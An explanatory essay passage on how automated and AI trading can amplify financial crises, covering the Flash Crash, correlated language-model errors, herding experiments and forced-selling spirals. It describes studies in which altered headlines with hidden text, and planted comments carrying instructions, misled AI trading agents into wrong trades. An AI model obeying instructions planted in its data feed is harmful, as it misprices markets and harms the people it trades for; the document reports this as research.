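*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an early version of the paper quoted above, concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The published version is more cautious. It uses account-level records of every E-mini trade to compare 6 May with the three days before. It found that as prices fell, the relationship between price changes and holdings did not change significantly for the 16 most active high-frequency accounts, but it did for the slower market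 makers.

The high-frequency traders could still have amplified the fall, because the same trading rule can be harmless in calm conditions and do damage in a crisis. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and prices fell further. They also could not have absorbed the whole sale, because investors who were building up or unwinding large positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought during the fall. That was more than eight times the most that the high-frequency traders ever held.

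Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen put more weight on broken links between markets. Normally an arbitrageur buys from a large seller in one market and quickly resells in another, so the seller indirectly reaches buyers in both. When arbitrage weakens, the seller reaches only local buyers (Menkveld 2017, *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*). Seconds before the crash, prices for the same shares began to differ unusually between exchanges, and the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first.

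The gap between futures and SPY persisted after the pause. When it was widest, E-minis were on sale for more than 1 percent less than buyers were offering for SPY. Arbitrageurs would normally have taken that profit at once. Yueshen estimates in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the gap cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

This account complicates the case against tight coupling, because the arbitrage that spread the price fall to New York also gave the seller more buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive" in their published paper, also called *The Flash Crash*. Arbitrageurs may have stopped because prices were already behaving strangely, in which case the break in arbitrage was partly an early symptom of the crash.

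In 2015 the US government also alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the crash by spoofing, which means placing large orders to mislead others, without intending to trade on them. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, checked the allegation by reconstructing the full list of orders millisecond by millisecond. They found a build-up of sell orders far from the current price, which fits the accusation, but on their sample days such build-ups had little or no relationship with later price changes. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash and find the regulators' explanation consistent with the data.

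Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of SPY trades began to arrive late at about the time the crash started, so traders received increasingly stale prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these reports as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. The labels may have caused the recovery, or the five-second pause may have been needed before the data could be corrected. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC Panel Issues Report on May 6 Flash Crash* (2010) notes that New York Stock Exchange quotes for 1,665 securities were also delayed, by 5 to 20 seconds or more, for over five minutes from 2:44. Traders who see contradictory prices have good reason to stop trading, but heavy trading may itself have caused the delays. Aldrich and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

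The fund's sale in an already nervous market remains the best-supported trigger. It is still unclear which amplifier mattered most, because nobody can rerun the day with one of them removed, and outside researchers have never seen the trading programs' code.

### Two speed asymmetries

The steepest part of the fall lasted about three and a half minutes, and Accenture's shares collapsed in seconds. The business school SMU Cox quotes its professor Mehrdad Samadi and co-authors as writing that such events happen "faster than the speed of human cognition". T/τ measures this difference in speed between machines and their overseers. An early warning would reduce T, because overseers could start to respond before the steepest growth. Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014) found that data on waiting orders could reliably signal a likely flash crash about a minute ahead. That is plenty of time for an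 automatic halt but hardly enough for exchanges to hold a conference call.

Automated traders also differ in speed. A market maker's quote is an open offer, and it becomes stale as soon as news changes what the asset is worth. A faster trader can then "snipe" the quote by buying at the old price before the market maker cancels it, profiting at the market maker's expense.

Kirilenko and colleagues found a pattern consistent with sniping in trading data from the days before the crash. High-frequency traders normally accounted for 34 percent of purchases made by accepting the best available sell offer. Their share rose to 58 percent in the last 100 contracts before a price increase and fell to 15 percent in the first 100 at the new price. The share of slower market makers rose only from 7 to 9 percent before an increase.

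Faster traders can also get out before slower ones. On 6 May the high-frequency traders sold part of their holdings before the pause, while the slower market makers kept theirs until after it. *Trading Across Fragmented Markets* describes a similar pattern in ordinary share trading. When a broker splits an order between several exchanges, other traders cancel orders faster than a human could in 90 percent of cases. In 45 percent, they send aggressive orders in the same direction. A few fast traders make most of these follow-on trades, and a split order moves the price almost twice as much as one on a single exchange.

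Slowing every machine by the same factor would give overseers more time, but the fastest machine would still arrive first. Some sniping would stop if every machine ran at the same speed, but that wouldn't give overseers any more time.

### The race for speed

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in 2015 that this second asymmetry drives a wasteful arms race. Exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival, so a firm that is even slightly faster than its rivals takes the whole profit from a stale quote. Firms will pay for that lead even though the public gains almost nothing when prices reflect news slightly sooner.

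Suppose two equally fast firms share $100 a day from stale quotes, and either can become faster for $30 a day. If only one upgrades, it takes the whole $100 and keeps $70, while the other gets nothing. If both upgrade, they still share the $100 and keep $20 each. Each firm earns more by upgrading, whatever the other does, so both upgrade. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves each firm $30 a day worse off than if neither had upgraded. The $100 comes from slower market makers, who recover their losses from all their customers by widening the spread between their buying and selling prices.

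Defenders of fast trading reply that it usually narrows spreads, because a market maker that can cancel quickly loses less to snipers and can quote better prices. High-frequency traders also supply a lot of liquidity. Over the three days before the crash, about half of their E-mini trading came from orders they had left waiting for others to accept, and they provided 34 percent of the contracts that buyers took at the best sell price.

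Both claims can be true, because speed helps a market maker cancel its own outdated quotes as well as snipe other traders' quotes. The spread also measures only the cost of a small trade. Someone who needs to sell 75,000 contracts depends on how many contracts others are willing to hold, and traders who aim to end the day with almost none will not hold many.

### Could AI make financial crises faster?

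The Flash Crash was over within an hour, and most prices recovered. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) study a more lasting kind of crisis, in which banks and funds withdraw money from each other or sell assets into a falling market. In their model, each institution faces a shock and chooses to run or to stay. Running becomes more attractive as more of the others run, which economists call strategic complementarity.

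A much simpler game than theirs illustrates the role of speed. Two institutions each choose to run or stay. An institution that gets out first loses c, and one that is still in when the other leaves loses a larger amount L. If both stay, neither loses anything. Let p be the probability that the other institution runs, and q the probability of getting out first if both run. Running is the better choice when

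p > c / (c(1 − q) + qL)

If c is 1 and L is 10, two equally fast institutions should each run once they think the other is more than 18 percent likely to. If one is fast enough to win the race 90 percent of the time, its threshold falls to 11 percent, while the slower one's rises to 53 percent. A speed advantage therefore gives an institution reason to run on weaker evidence that the other will. If both buy the same technology, the threshold returns to 18 percent for each. In this game, speeding up both institutions equally doesn't make a run more likely, but it does make a run take less time once it starts.

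Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI worsens crises by processing information better, relying on common data and acting quickly, in a system where those who run already encourage others to run. It amplifies the existing weaknesses of too much borrowing, assets that are hard to sell and poor information about who owes what. In a policy brief, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) write that AI does not appear to pose a fundamental threat to financial stability by itself. It could calm a market, depending on the severity of the shock and the objectives that institutions give their systems. They accept that algorithmic trading usually improves liquidity, but they still expect crises to become faster and more severe. They think the likelihood of a crisis depends on how effectively the authorities use AI themselves.

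The conclusion that AI will speed up crises is theoretical and depends on how much authority institutions give their AI systems. Human decisions can be the main source of delay in a run. If a bank's treasurer must approve every large withdrawal, the bank can't withdraw money faster than the treasurer approves it, however quickly its software recommends doing so. This delay protects the wider system only if other banks also require approval, and a bank that expects its rivals to drop the requirement has a reason to drop it first.

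## Why do separately designed systems make the same move?

Banks can also withdraw their money on the same day without watching each other, if each bank's software processes the same news and produces the same decision. Their actions are then correlated through a common cause, without the link between systems that a reaction would require. Systems built by different people can come to share a common cause in at least five ways.

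### Five routes to correlation

Copying is the most direct reason that separately designed systems make the same move. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When an image-processing version of Meta's Llama and a related text-only version were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. For a model from Google and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87 percent, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them.

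Developers who don't copy each other may still train their models on similar material. Large models learn from much of the same internet text, and some also learn from other models' output. Developers then use similar methods to make the answers more helpful. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit that traces similar behaviour across model families to these practices.

Systems that share nothing else can make the same move because they use the same data feed. During the Flash Crash, everyone who relied on the delayed reports of SPY trades saw the same stale prices. False news can have the same effect. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered headlines on a single day with look-alike letters and hidden text. Annual trading returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by as much as 17.7.

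Identical thresholds make systems act at the same moment. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated traders that all started with the same amount of cash and number of shares. The traders tended to run out of cash or shares at about the same time, whichever language model controlled them. Funds with the same loss limit can sell together for the same reason, and generators with the same frequency setting can disconnect together.

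Finally, competition can lead separate firms to make the same choice. On 6 May 2010, arbitrageurs at different firms bought futures and sold shares because that was the profitable trade. Similarly, each firm choosing an AI model does best with the most capable one, even if everybody would be better off with a wider variety of models in use. Suppose one model is right 92 percent of the time and another 87 percent. No single firm has a reason to choose the second, so they all use the first and make the same mistakes in 8 percent of cases.

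### The variance floor and the effective number

Suppose N systems each take an action, such as buying or selling some number of shares. Each action has variance σ², and any two actions have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The covariance of any two is then ρσ². To get the variance of the average action, add up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances and divide by N²:

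[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks as N grows because the systems' individual quirks cancel out. The term ρσ² does not depend on N, so adding more systems cannot bring the total below ρσ².

If n fully independent systems took the same kind of action, their average would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting this equal to the expression above gives the effective number of decision-makers:

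n = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Statisticians have long used this formula for surveys in which neighbours tend to give similar answers. As N grows, n approaches 1/ρ. When ρ is 0.5, a thousand systems count as 1,000/500.5, or about two.

| Number of systems | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

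A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice by comparing two systems, yet it reduces a thousand of them to 91.

Correlation also makes the first push in an escalation larger. Suppose a thousand traders each buy or sell one share, with equal probability. If they act independently, their net order has a standard deviation of about 32 shares. If the correlation between each pair of traders is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 707 shares, or 22 times as large, even before any trader reacts to another.

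### Seven AI traders, 64 scenarios

Ross and colleagues measured ρ for AI traders. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its underlying value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. Each model responded to every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its orders.

Some agreement between traders is useful. If a share worth $120 is selling for $100, sensible traders buy it, which helps correct the price. Ross and colleagues therefore estimated how strongly each model responded to the price gap, removed the part of its orders explained by that response, and compared what was left for each of the 21 pairs of models.

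These remaining orders matched more closely when the two models in a pair were more capable on average, whether the researchers measured capability by an exam-style benchmark or by users' votes between competing answers. Whether the same company had made both models had no significant effect. The variance floor was 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model, so ρ was about 0.5. Adding more such traders to a market could not make their average remaining order vary much less than the average for two independent traders.

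The 21 pairs come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so they provide less evidence than 21 separate observations would. Weaker models may also behave more erratically, and random variation lowers a model's correlation with every other model. Averaging five responses reduces this problem but does not remove it. The remaining orders are also not necessarily mistakes, because two good traders might respond to a trend or an analyst's view in the same sensible way.

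### Why agreement on a correct signal stabilises a market

Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market with a single share. Its underlying value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to $90 after two thirds. The other traders placed random orders. Each market used only one of three models, and the researchers ran every condition five times with different random numbers.

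Prices followed the underlying value more closely as AI traders replaced random ones, and most closely with the model that traded most aggressively against mispricing. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite ordered about 1.5 shares for each dollar of mispricing, and the price ended up $1.33 from the underlying value on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model, ordered 1.15 shares per dollar, and the average gap was $2.10.

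Agreement helps here because it strengthens negative feedback. In each round, the price changes by δ times the average order, where δ is larger in a market with few waiting orders. Suppose a fraction s of the traders order λ shares for each dollar of mispricing, while the others' random orders roughly cancel. Each round then multiplies the gap between price and value by

1 − δλs

If δλ is 0.4 and every trader responds to the gap, a $20 gap shrinks to $1.56 in five rounds. If only half of them respond, it shrinks to $6.55. If half buy and half sell in equal amounts, the gap stays at $20.

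This has the same form as the room-temperature controller, with a gain of δλs, so traders who agree on a correct signal still destabilise the market if the gain exceeds 2. In Ross and colleagues' simulations, replacing random traders with AI traders increased peak instability, even though average pricing improved.

The signal also has to come from outside the traders' own behaviour. The simulated share had an underlying value that orders could not change. If every trader instead takes a falling price as evidence that the share is worth less, their agreement creates positive feedback.

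### A shared false story

In another version of the market, every AI trader read eight comments per round saying that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high and telling traders to use a lower estimate. When the displayed value rose to $120, a trader that believed the comments would estimate the true value at no more than $96. A share priced at $100 looked overpriced, so the trader sold when it should have bought.

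The feedback loop that had corrected the price now drove it towards the wrong value, and the pricing error grew with the share of AI traders. When they made up the whole market, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 54 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's orders, 68 percent of Gemini's and 42 percent of Sonnet's moved the price towards the underlying value. With eight generic comments that pointed in no consistent direction, the figure was 100 percent for all three models.

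The experiment had only three runs per condition. Because the comments included an instruction, it partly measured how readily the models followed instructions, and a model that ignored its data provider's instructions might have done better. Each market again used a single model, so the experiment could not show whether a mix of models would have resisted the story. Ross and colleagues also did not test how the number of traders affects the results. Their simulation is therefore better evidence for the danger of a common data feed than for their broader claim that more capable models make markets riskier.

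### How similar are language models' mistakes?

Larger studies outside trading have also found correlated errors. In Kim and colleagues' set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. In a second set of 349 models, which answered questions with more options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. When more accurate models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and designs.

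Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with 20 employers. Each employer picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of the applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random and independent, 0.3 percent would have got none. Some of those excluded were presumably poor candidates, so not all of the difference is error.

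Several groups have calculated the effective number for panels of models that judge text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on fewer than one item on average. A model was counted as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, which may not be a mistake on an ambiguous item. On similar tasks, groups of ten human labels had effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8.

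Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three newer models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of answers. Each model chose the better answer 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The estimated correlation between their errors was 0.56, though the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.68 because each model made only around 30 errors.

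| Group | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Three frontier judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Ten judges built from five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |

Models from different companies still tend to make the same errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The 21 configurations were equivalent to 2.6 independent judges. In Kohli's panel the difference was much smaller, at 0.44 against 0.39, and Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among frontier models. A difference in capability mattered more, with the errors of a frontier model and a small open model correlating at only 0.07.

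One explanation is that some questions are hard for every strong model. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, and the correlation between frontier models barely changed on their main test. But they measured difficulty by the small models' results, and strong models may find different questions hard. They also trained small judges with a common reinforcement learning method and found no increase in correlation, so the cause remains unknown.

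A high correlation can also come from the way a study defines an error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models' forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions and found their errors correlated at 0.77. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster will have given it too low a probability. Even forecasters who had never shared any data would have correlated errors by this measure, so 0.77 overstates how alike the models are.

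The average correlation can also hide the cases that matter most for escalation, when every system fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, while the correlations between pairs of models implied about 2.3 percent. Two groups with the same pairwise correlations can differ in how often all their members fail together, so the effective number alone cannot measure this risk. Chen's estimate rests on 17 problems, and a wrong answer in the answer key would look the same as a failure by all 67 models.

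Similar wording is harder to interpret than similar errors. A 2025 paper claimed that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind". Its main example was that metaphors about time fell into two clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. The researchers collected 750 such metaphors from 15 models and found one dominant image and many rarer ones, although 80.5 percent of the responses compared time to a river. Time was also one of the least varied of their 12 topics, and nobody had asked people to write metaphors for comparison.

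Some models do differ. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 questions and found a correlation of 0.90 within one group, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two with the best scores. This is evidence against the idea that better models always err alike. Models also respond very differently to nuclear-crisis scenarios written by experts, so a correlation measured on one task is a poor guide to the correlation on another.

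### The Federal Reserve's herding experiments

In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could lead to herding, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). Later that year, Fed researchers Hansen and Lee found in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025) that AI agents herded less than people. They repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, with four language models in place of the professionals.

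Eight traders took turns trading an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each received a private signal that was right 70 percent of the time and could see the price and the earlier trades. Traders were following their signal if they bought after a good one and sold after a bad one, and herding if they bought either way because others had been buying.

When the traders knew for certain that the asset's value had changed, the AI agents followed their signals in 61 percent of decisions and the professionals in 46 percent. In a market where such changes were rare, the figures were 97 and 51 percent. The AI agents made the same trade regardless of their signal in at most 9 percent of decisions, and in those cases they traded against the crowd. The professionals ignored their signal in up to 19 percent of decisions.

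This doesn't contradict the evidence of correlation, because herding is a reaction to what others do. In Hansen and Lee's 2026 presentation of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, three of the four models followed their signals in every decision in the market where changes were rare. They did not herd, but they all used the same rule. They also shared the weakness of never following the crowd, even though the earlier trades contained useful information and following the crowd would have been profitable in about 37 percent of the AI agents' decisions.

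That common rule is fairly safe when the signals are independent. Two such signals, each right 70 percent of the time, have a correlation of only 0.16. If all eight traders bought their signal from the same provider, the correlation would be 1 and they would all trade the same way, though each would still count in the experiment as following its own signal.

Instructions can also change the result. After the researchers told the AI agents when following the crowd would be profitable, the agents followed it in 47 percent of decisions. The professionals, who had no such guidance, did so in 4 percent. A bank that wanted its trading system to make money would probably give it similar guidance. The four models, which include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3, are also well behind current ones.

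Agents in the song experiment did follow the crowd, but unlike Hansen and Lee's agents, they had no signal of known accuracy and no price to compare it with. More capable models were less likely to follow the crowd, but in Kim and colleagues' data they shared more of their errors. Greater capability might therefore make systems react less to each other while making their errors more correlated.

Experiments with whole markets have also produced mixed results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that AI traders kept prices near the underlying value and ended up with more similar portfolios than people did. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) also found less variety among AI agents than among people. But the AI traders in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) expected past price movements to continue, and shared beliefs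 of this kind can inflate a bubble.

Ren and colleagues found no measurements of herding in live trading. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents rely more on the crowd when markets are under stress. If they do, a correlation measured on calm days will underestimate how many of them sell together in a crisis.

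## How do crowded strategies turn a loss into a collapse?

Funds that sell together lower the price of whatever they all hold, and the lower price can force them to sell again. The size of the collapse depends on how much the funds have borrowed, how much of the market they own and how many buyers remain.

### The arithmetic of forced selling

Suppose a fund has assets of 100, financed by 80 of debt and 20 of its own capital, or equity. Its leverage (assets divided by equity) is 5. If the assets lose 1, they fall to 99, equity falls to 19, and leverage rises to about 5.2. At a leverage of 5, equity of 19 supports assets of only 95, so the fund must sell 4 and use the money to repay debt. In general, a fund that keeps its leverage at L sells L − 1 for every 1 it loses.

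Suppose such funds hold a share α of the market, and selling 1 percent of the market lowers the price by λ percent. When the price falls by 1 percent, the funds sell 4α percent of the market, which lowers the price by another 4αλ percent. The loop gain is therefore about 4αλ, and the successive falls add up to 1/(1 − 4αλ) times the first.

If α is 10 percent and λ is 1, the gain is 0.4 and a 1 percent fall becomes 1.67 percent. If the funds hold 25 percent of the market, the gain reaches 1 and the selling has no limit within the model. With more leverage, the gain reaches 1 at a smaller market share.

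| Leverage | Sales per 1 lost | Multiplier (α = 10%, λ = 1) | Critical share (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.11 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.67 | 25% |
| 8 | 7 | 3.33 | 14% |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 11% |

Keeping leverage constant is prudent for a single fund whose sales are too small to move the price, but it becomes dangerous when other funds follow the same rule.

The calculation assumes that each extra sale lowers the price as much as the one before. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) derives a similar critical share for portfolios run by AI agents, then relaxes this assumption. If price impact follows a square-root law, a sale four times as large lowers the price only twice as far, so the gain shrinks as the selling grows. In Kohli's simulation, the selling did not become explosive at any share up to 15 percent of the market. But impact also rises with volatility,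 so the same funds can have a low gain on a calm day and a much higher one in a crisis.

### October 1987: a common selling rule

In 1987 many institutions followed a selling rule that vendors marketed as portfolio insurance. A computer model set how much of a portfolio to hold in shares and lowered that proportion as the market fell. After a 10 percent fall, a typical model prescribed selling more than 20 percent of the portfolio. Most of these programs sold stock index futures, which were quicker and cheaper to trade than shares.

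A US government inquiry, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion in assets, a total that had more than quadrupled during the year. Pension funds that adopted the strategy typically bought more shares because they expected to be able to sell quickly if prices fell. The inquiry's report, often known as the Brady report, called this expectation an "illusion of liquidity".

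Bad trade figures and a proposed tax on corporate takeovers started the decline on Wednesday 14 October. By Friday's close the market had fallen about 10 percent. The models therefore required the insurers to make at least $12 billion of sales, but they had completed less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70 percent of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could predict these sales, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

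On Monday 19 October, portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, more than 40 percent of futures trading excluding trades by market makers. Three of them also sold nearly $2 billion of shares directly. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent. Over the four trading days of the decline, only 3 percent of all US shares changed hands, but the market lost about $1 trillion in value.

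The timing of the trades gives the task force some support. Between 11:40 a.m. and 2 p.m. on Monday, insurers accounted for 41 percent of futures trading outside the market makers, and the Dow fell by almost 9 percent. One institution then stopped after selling 13 batches of shares worth nearly $100 million each. Arbitrageurs, whose trades had been carrying the selling pressure from futures to shares, slowed down at about the same time, and the Dow briefly recovered. But it lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes of trading, after the link between the two markets broke and buyers stayed away.

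The forced-selling formula gives a rough estimate of the gain from portfolio insurance. A rule that sells 20 percent of a portfolio after a 10 percent fall reacts about as strongly as a fund with leverage of 3. The insured portfolios made up 2 or 3 percent of a market worth somewhat more than $3 trillion, so the gain was about 0.05λ. It would exceed 1 only if selling 1 percent of the market lowered prices by more than about 20 percent. Estimates of price impact vary too much to rule that out. For the 2010 futures sale, Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate was 20 times the conventional one.

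The CFTC (1988), the futures regulator, rejected the idea of a cascade. It concluded that the interaction of portfolio insurance and arbitrage was at most a short-lived adjustment between futures and share prices, caused by a general fall in what investors thought shares were worth. Foreign markets give this view some support. London had fallen 10 percent by midday on Monday, before New York opened, although some of the sellers there were American mutual funds trying to get out early. Portfolio insurance very probably made the fall faster and deeper, but nobody has established how far prices would have fallen without it.

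### August 2007: common holdings

The funds that lost heavily in August 2007 had similar holdings. They were quantitative "market-neutral" hedge funds, which use models to choose shares, buying those they expect to do well and selling short an equal value of those they expect to do badly. A short seller sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back for less. Since gains on one side should offset losses on the other, a general rise or fall in the market should hardly affect such a fund.

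Because the funds' positions were secret, Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day, the strategy bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and sold short the best. They also estimated its returns with leverage of 8:1, meaning $4 of purchases and $4 of short sales for every $1 of capital.

| Date | Strategy, unleveraged | Strategy, 8:1 leverage | S&P 500 |
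|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds suddenly liquidated their portfolios, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. A market-neutral fund that liquidates sells the shares it owns, which lowers their prices, and buys back the shares it has sold short, which raises theirs. Any fund with the same positions loses on both its long and short positions. Those losses led other funds to cut their positions, and their trades moved prices further in the same directions.

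The funds had similar positions because they searched the same historical data for the same patterns, and many also used the same commercial risk models. Competition had also made them more fragile. The simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 0.57 percent in 1998 to 0.13 percent in 2007, while assets in the two main fund categories grew to more than $160 billion. Khandani and Lo assume leverage of 2:1 in 1998. To earn the same return in 2007, a fund would have needed almost 9:1. Crowding can therefore raise both the funds' share of the market and their leverage, and the loop gain depends on both.

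Cutting risk cost funds money. With 8:1 leverage, $100 on Tuesday morning would have fallen to about $75 by Thursday night. A fund that kept its positions would have recovered to about $93 on Friday, but one that had halved them would have reached only $84.

In a second paper on the episode, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of about 805 million trades. They found signs that the selling began in July and surged for 45 minutes on 1 August and for longer on the morning of 6 August. A simulated market-making strategy lost money that week but was profitable before and after it. They inferred that market makers began to withdraw capital on 8 August, which left fewer buyers for the funds' sales.

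They call both papers speculative because the evidence is indirect. In the first, they assumed that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. In the second, they thought that even the funds involved might not have understood the wider situation.

### Liquidity spirals

Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen published a general account of this process in 2009. They connect two kinds of liquidity: how easily traders can borrow, and how easily they can sell without moving the price. When either becomes harder, the other can too.

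In their first loop, shown in the leverage example, losses reduce a fund's capital, the fund sells, and the lower price causes more losses. The second loop involves the lender, which requires a borrower to finance part of each position, called the margin, with its own money. A margin of 20 percent allows leverage of 5. When prices swing more widely, lenders often demand a higher margin to protect themselves.

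Suppose the lender responds to the fund's loss of 1 by raising the margin from 20 to 25 percent. The fund's maximum leverage falls to 4, so its equity of 19 can support assets of only 76, and it must sell 23 instead of 4. If the new sales make prices more volatile, lenders have reason to raise the margin again.

Market makers and bargain hunters borrow too, so higher margins also reduce how much they can buy. Each forced sale then lowers the price more. With leverage of 5 and a 10 percent market share, an increase in λ from 1 to 2.5 raises the gain from 0.4 to 1, even if nobody borrows more or buys another share.

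In a review of research on the 2007–08 crisis, Khandani and Lo cite Brunnermeier, who observed that the expected mortgage losses were about as large as the loss from a 2 to 3 percent fall in the US stock market. Investors regularly absorb falls of that size, so he argued that spirals must have amplified the initial loss. Khandani and Lo also cite evidence that US investment banks increased their leverage when their balance sheets grew and reduced it when their balance sheets shrank. Such a bank sells more after a loss than a fund that only restores its old leverage.

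### Automatic liquidation in October 2025

A hedge fund manager can negotiate with a lender or delay a sale, but on cryptocurrency exchanges, software closes a trader's position. Much of the trading there is in perpetual futures, contracts that track a currency's price and have no expiry date. Chitra (2025) notes in *Autodeleveraging* that some exchanges allow leverage of up to 125 times, compared with 10 to 15 times for stock index futures in Chicago.

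Suppose a trader deposits $1,000 and takes a $10,000 position that gains when the price rises. A 10 percent fall would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange might close the position automatically after a fall of 9 percent. If the price drops by 12 percent before the sale goes through, the loss is $1,200 and the account is $200 short. An insurance fund covers such shortfalls. When the fund can't cover them, the exchange may cancel part of the profitable positions on the other side, which is called auto-deleveraging.

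On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell by more than 14 percent, from $122,574 to $104,783, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) reports that exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of leveraged positions in about a day. Amberdata's *How 3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* counts $9.89 billion over 14 hours, 70 percent of it within 40 minutes. The lower total may leave out the exchange Hyperliquid, which handled more than $10 billion of the liquidations according to CryptoSlate's *Weekend 'Crypto Black Friday' liquidation cascade*. Outsiders cannot easily check the totals because Binance, another large exchange, no longer publishes data on individual liquidations (*Where does the criticality live?*, 2026).

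Hyperliquid does publish every forced trade. Garcia Seuma (2026) used its records in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* to estimate the branching ratio, multiplying the price impact of each forced dollar by the value of positions that a given price move would liquidate. The ratio was only about 0.1 to 0.2, meaning each dollar of forced selling directly triggered about 10 to 20 cents more. The whole chain added about 11 to 25 percent to the original forced selling.

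The largest liquidation event on record was therefore far from a runaway chain reaction, at least within this exchange. The tariff news and the market-wide fall it started probably set off most of the liquidations directly. Hyperliquid's backstop took over 63 percent of the forced sales, which kept them from lowering the price on the open market. But a ratio for one exchange doesn't measure any loop that runs through others. A forced sale on Hyperliquid could lower prices on Binance and trigger liquidations there, which could then affect Hyperliquid again.

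Still, 88 percent of the selling came in the first 30 minutes. Across the crypto crashes that Garcia Seuma studied, liquidity deteriorated much as Brunnermeier and Pedersen's account suggests. On Hyperliquid, the quoted price impact of a trade rose on average to between 3 and 9 times its usual level. The severity of a crash depended on the size of the shock, how many leveraged positions lay in the price's path and how far liquidity fell. The branching ratio before a crash did not predict its severity, so a collapse can be very large even if its loop gain stays well below 1.

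Chitra calculates that the backstop, Hyperliquid's auto-deleveraging, closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes and took $45 million to $52 million more from profitable traders than was needed to cover the shortfall. Some traders hold such positions to protect themselves against falling prices, and losing that protection during a crash could give them a reason to sell other assets.

### AI traders that sell everything at once

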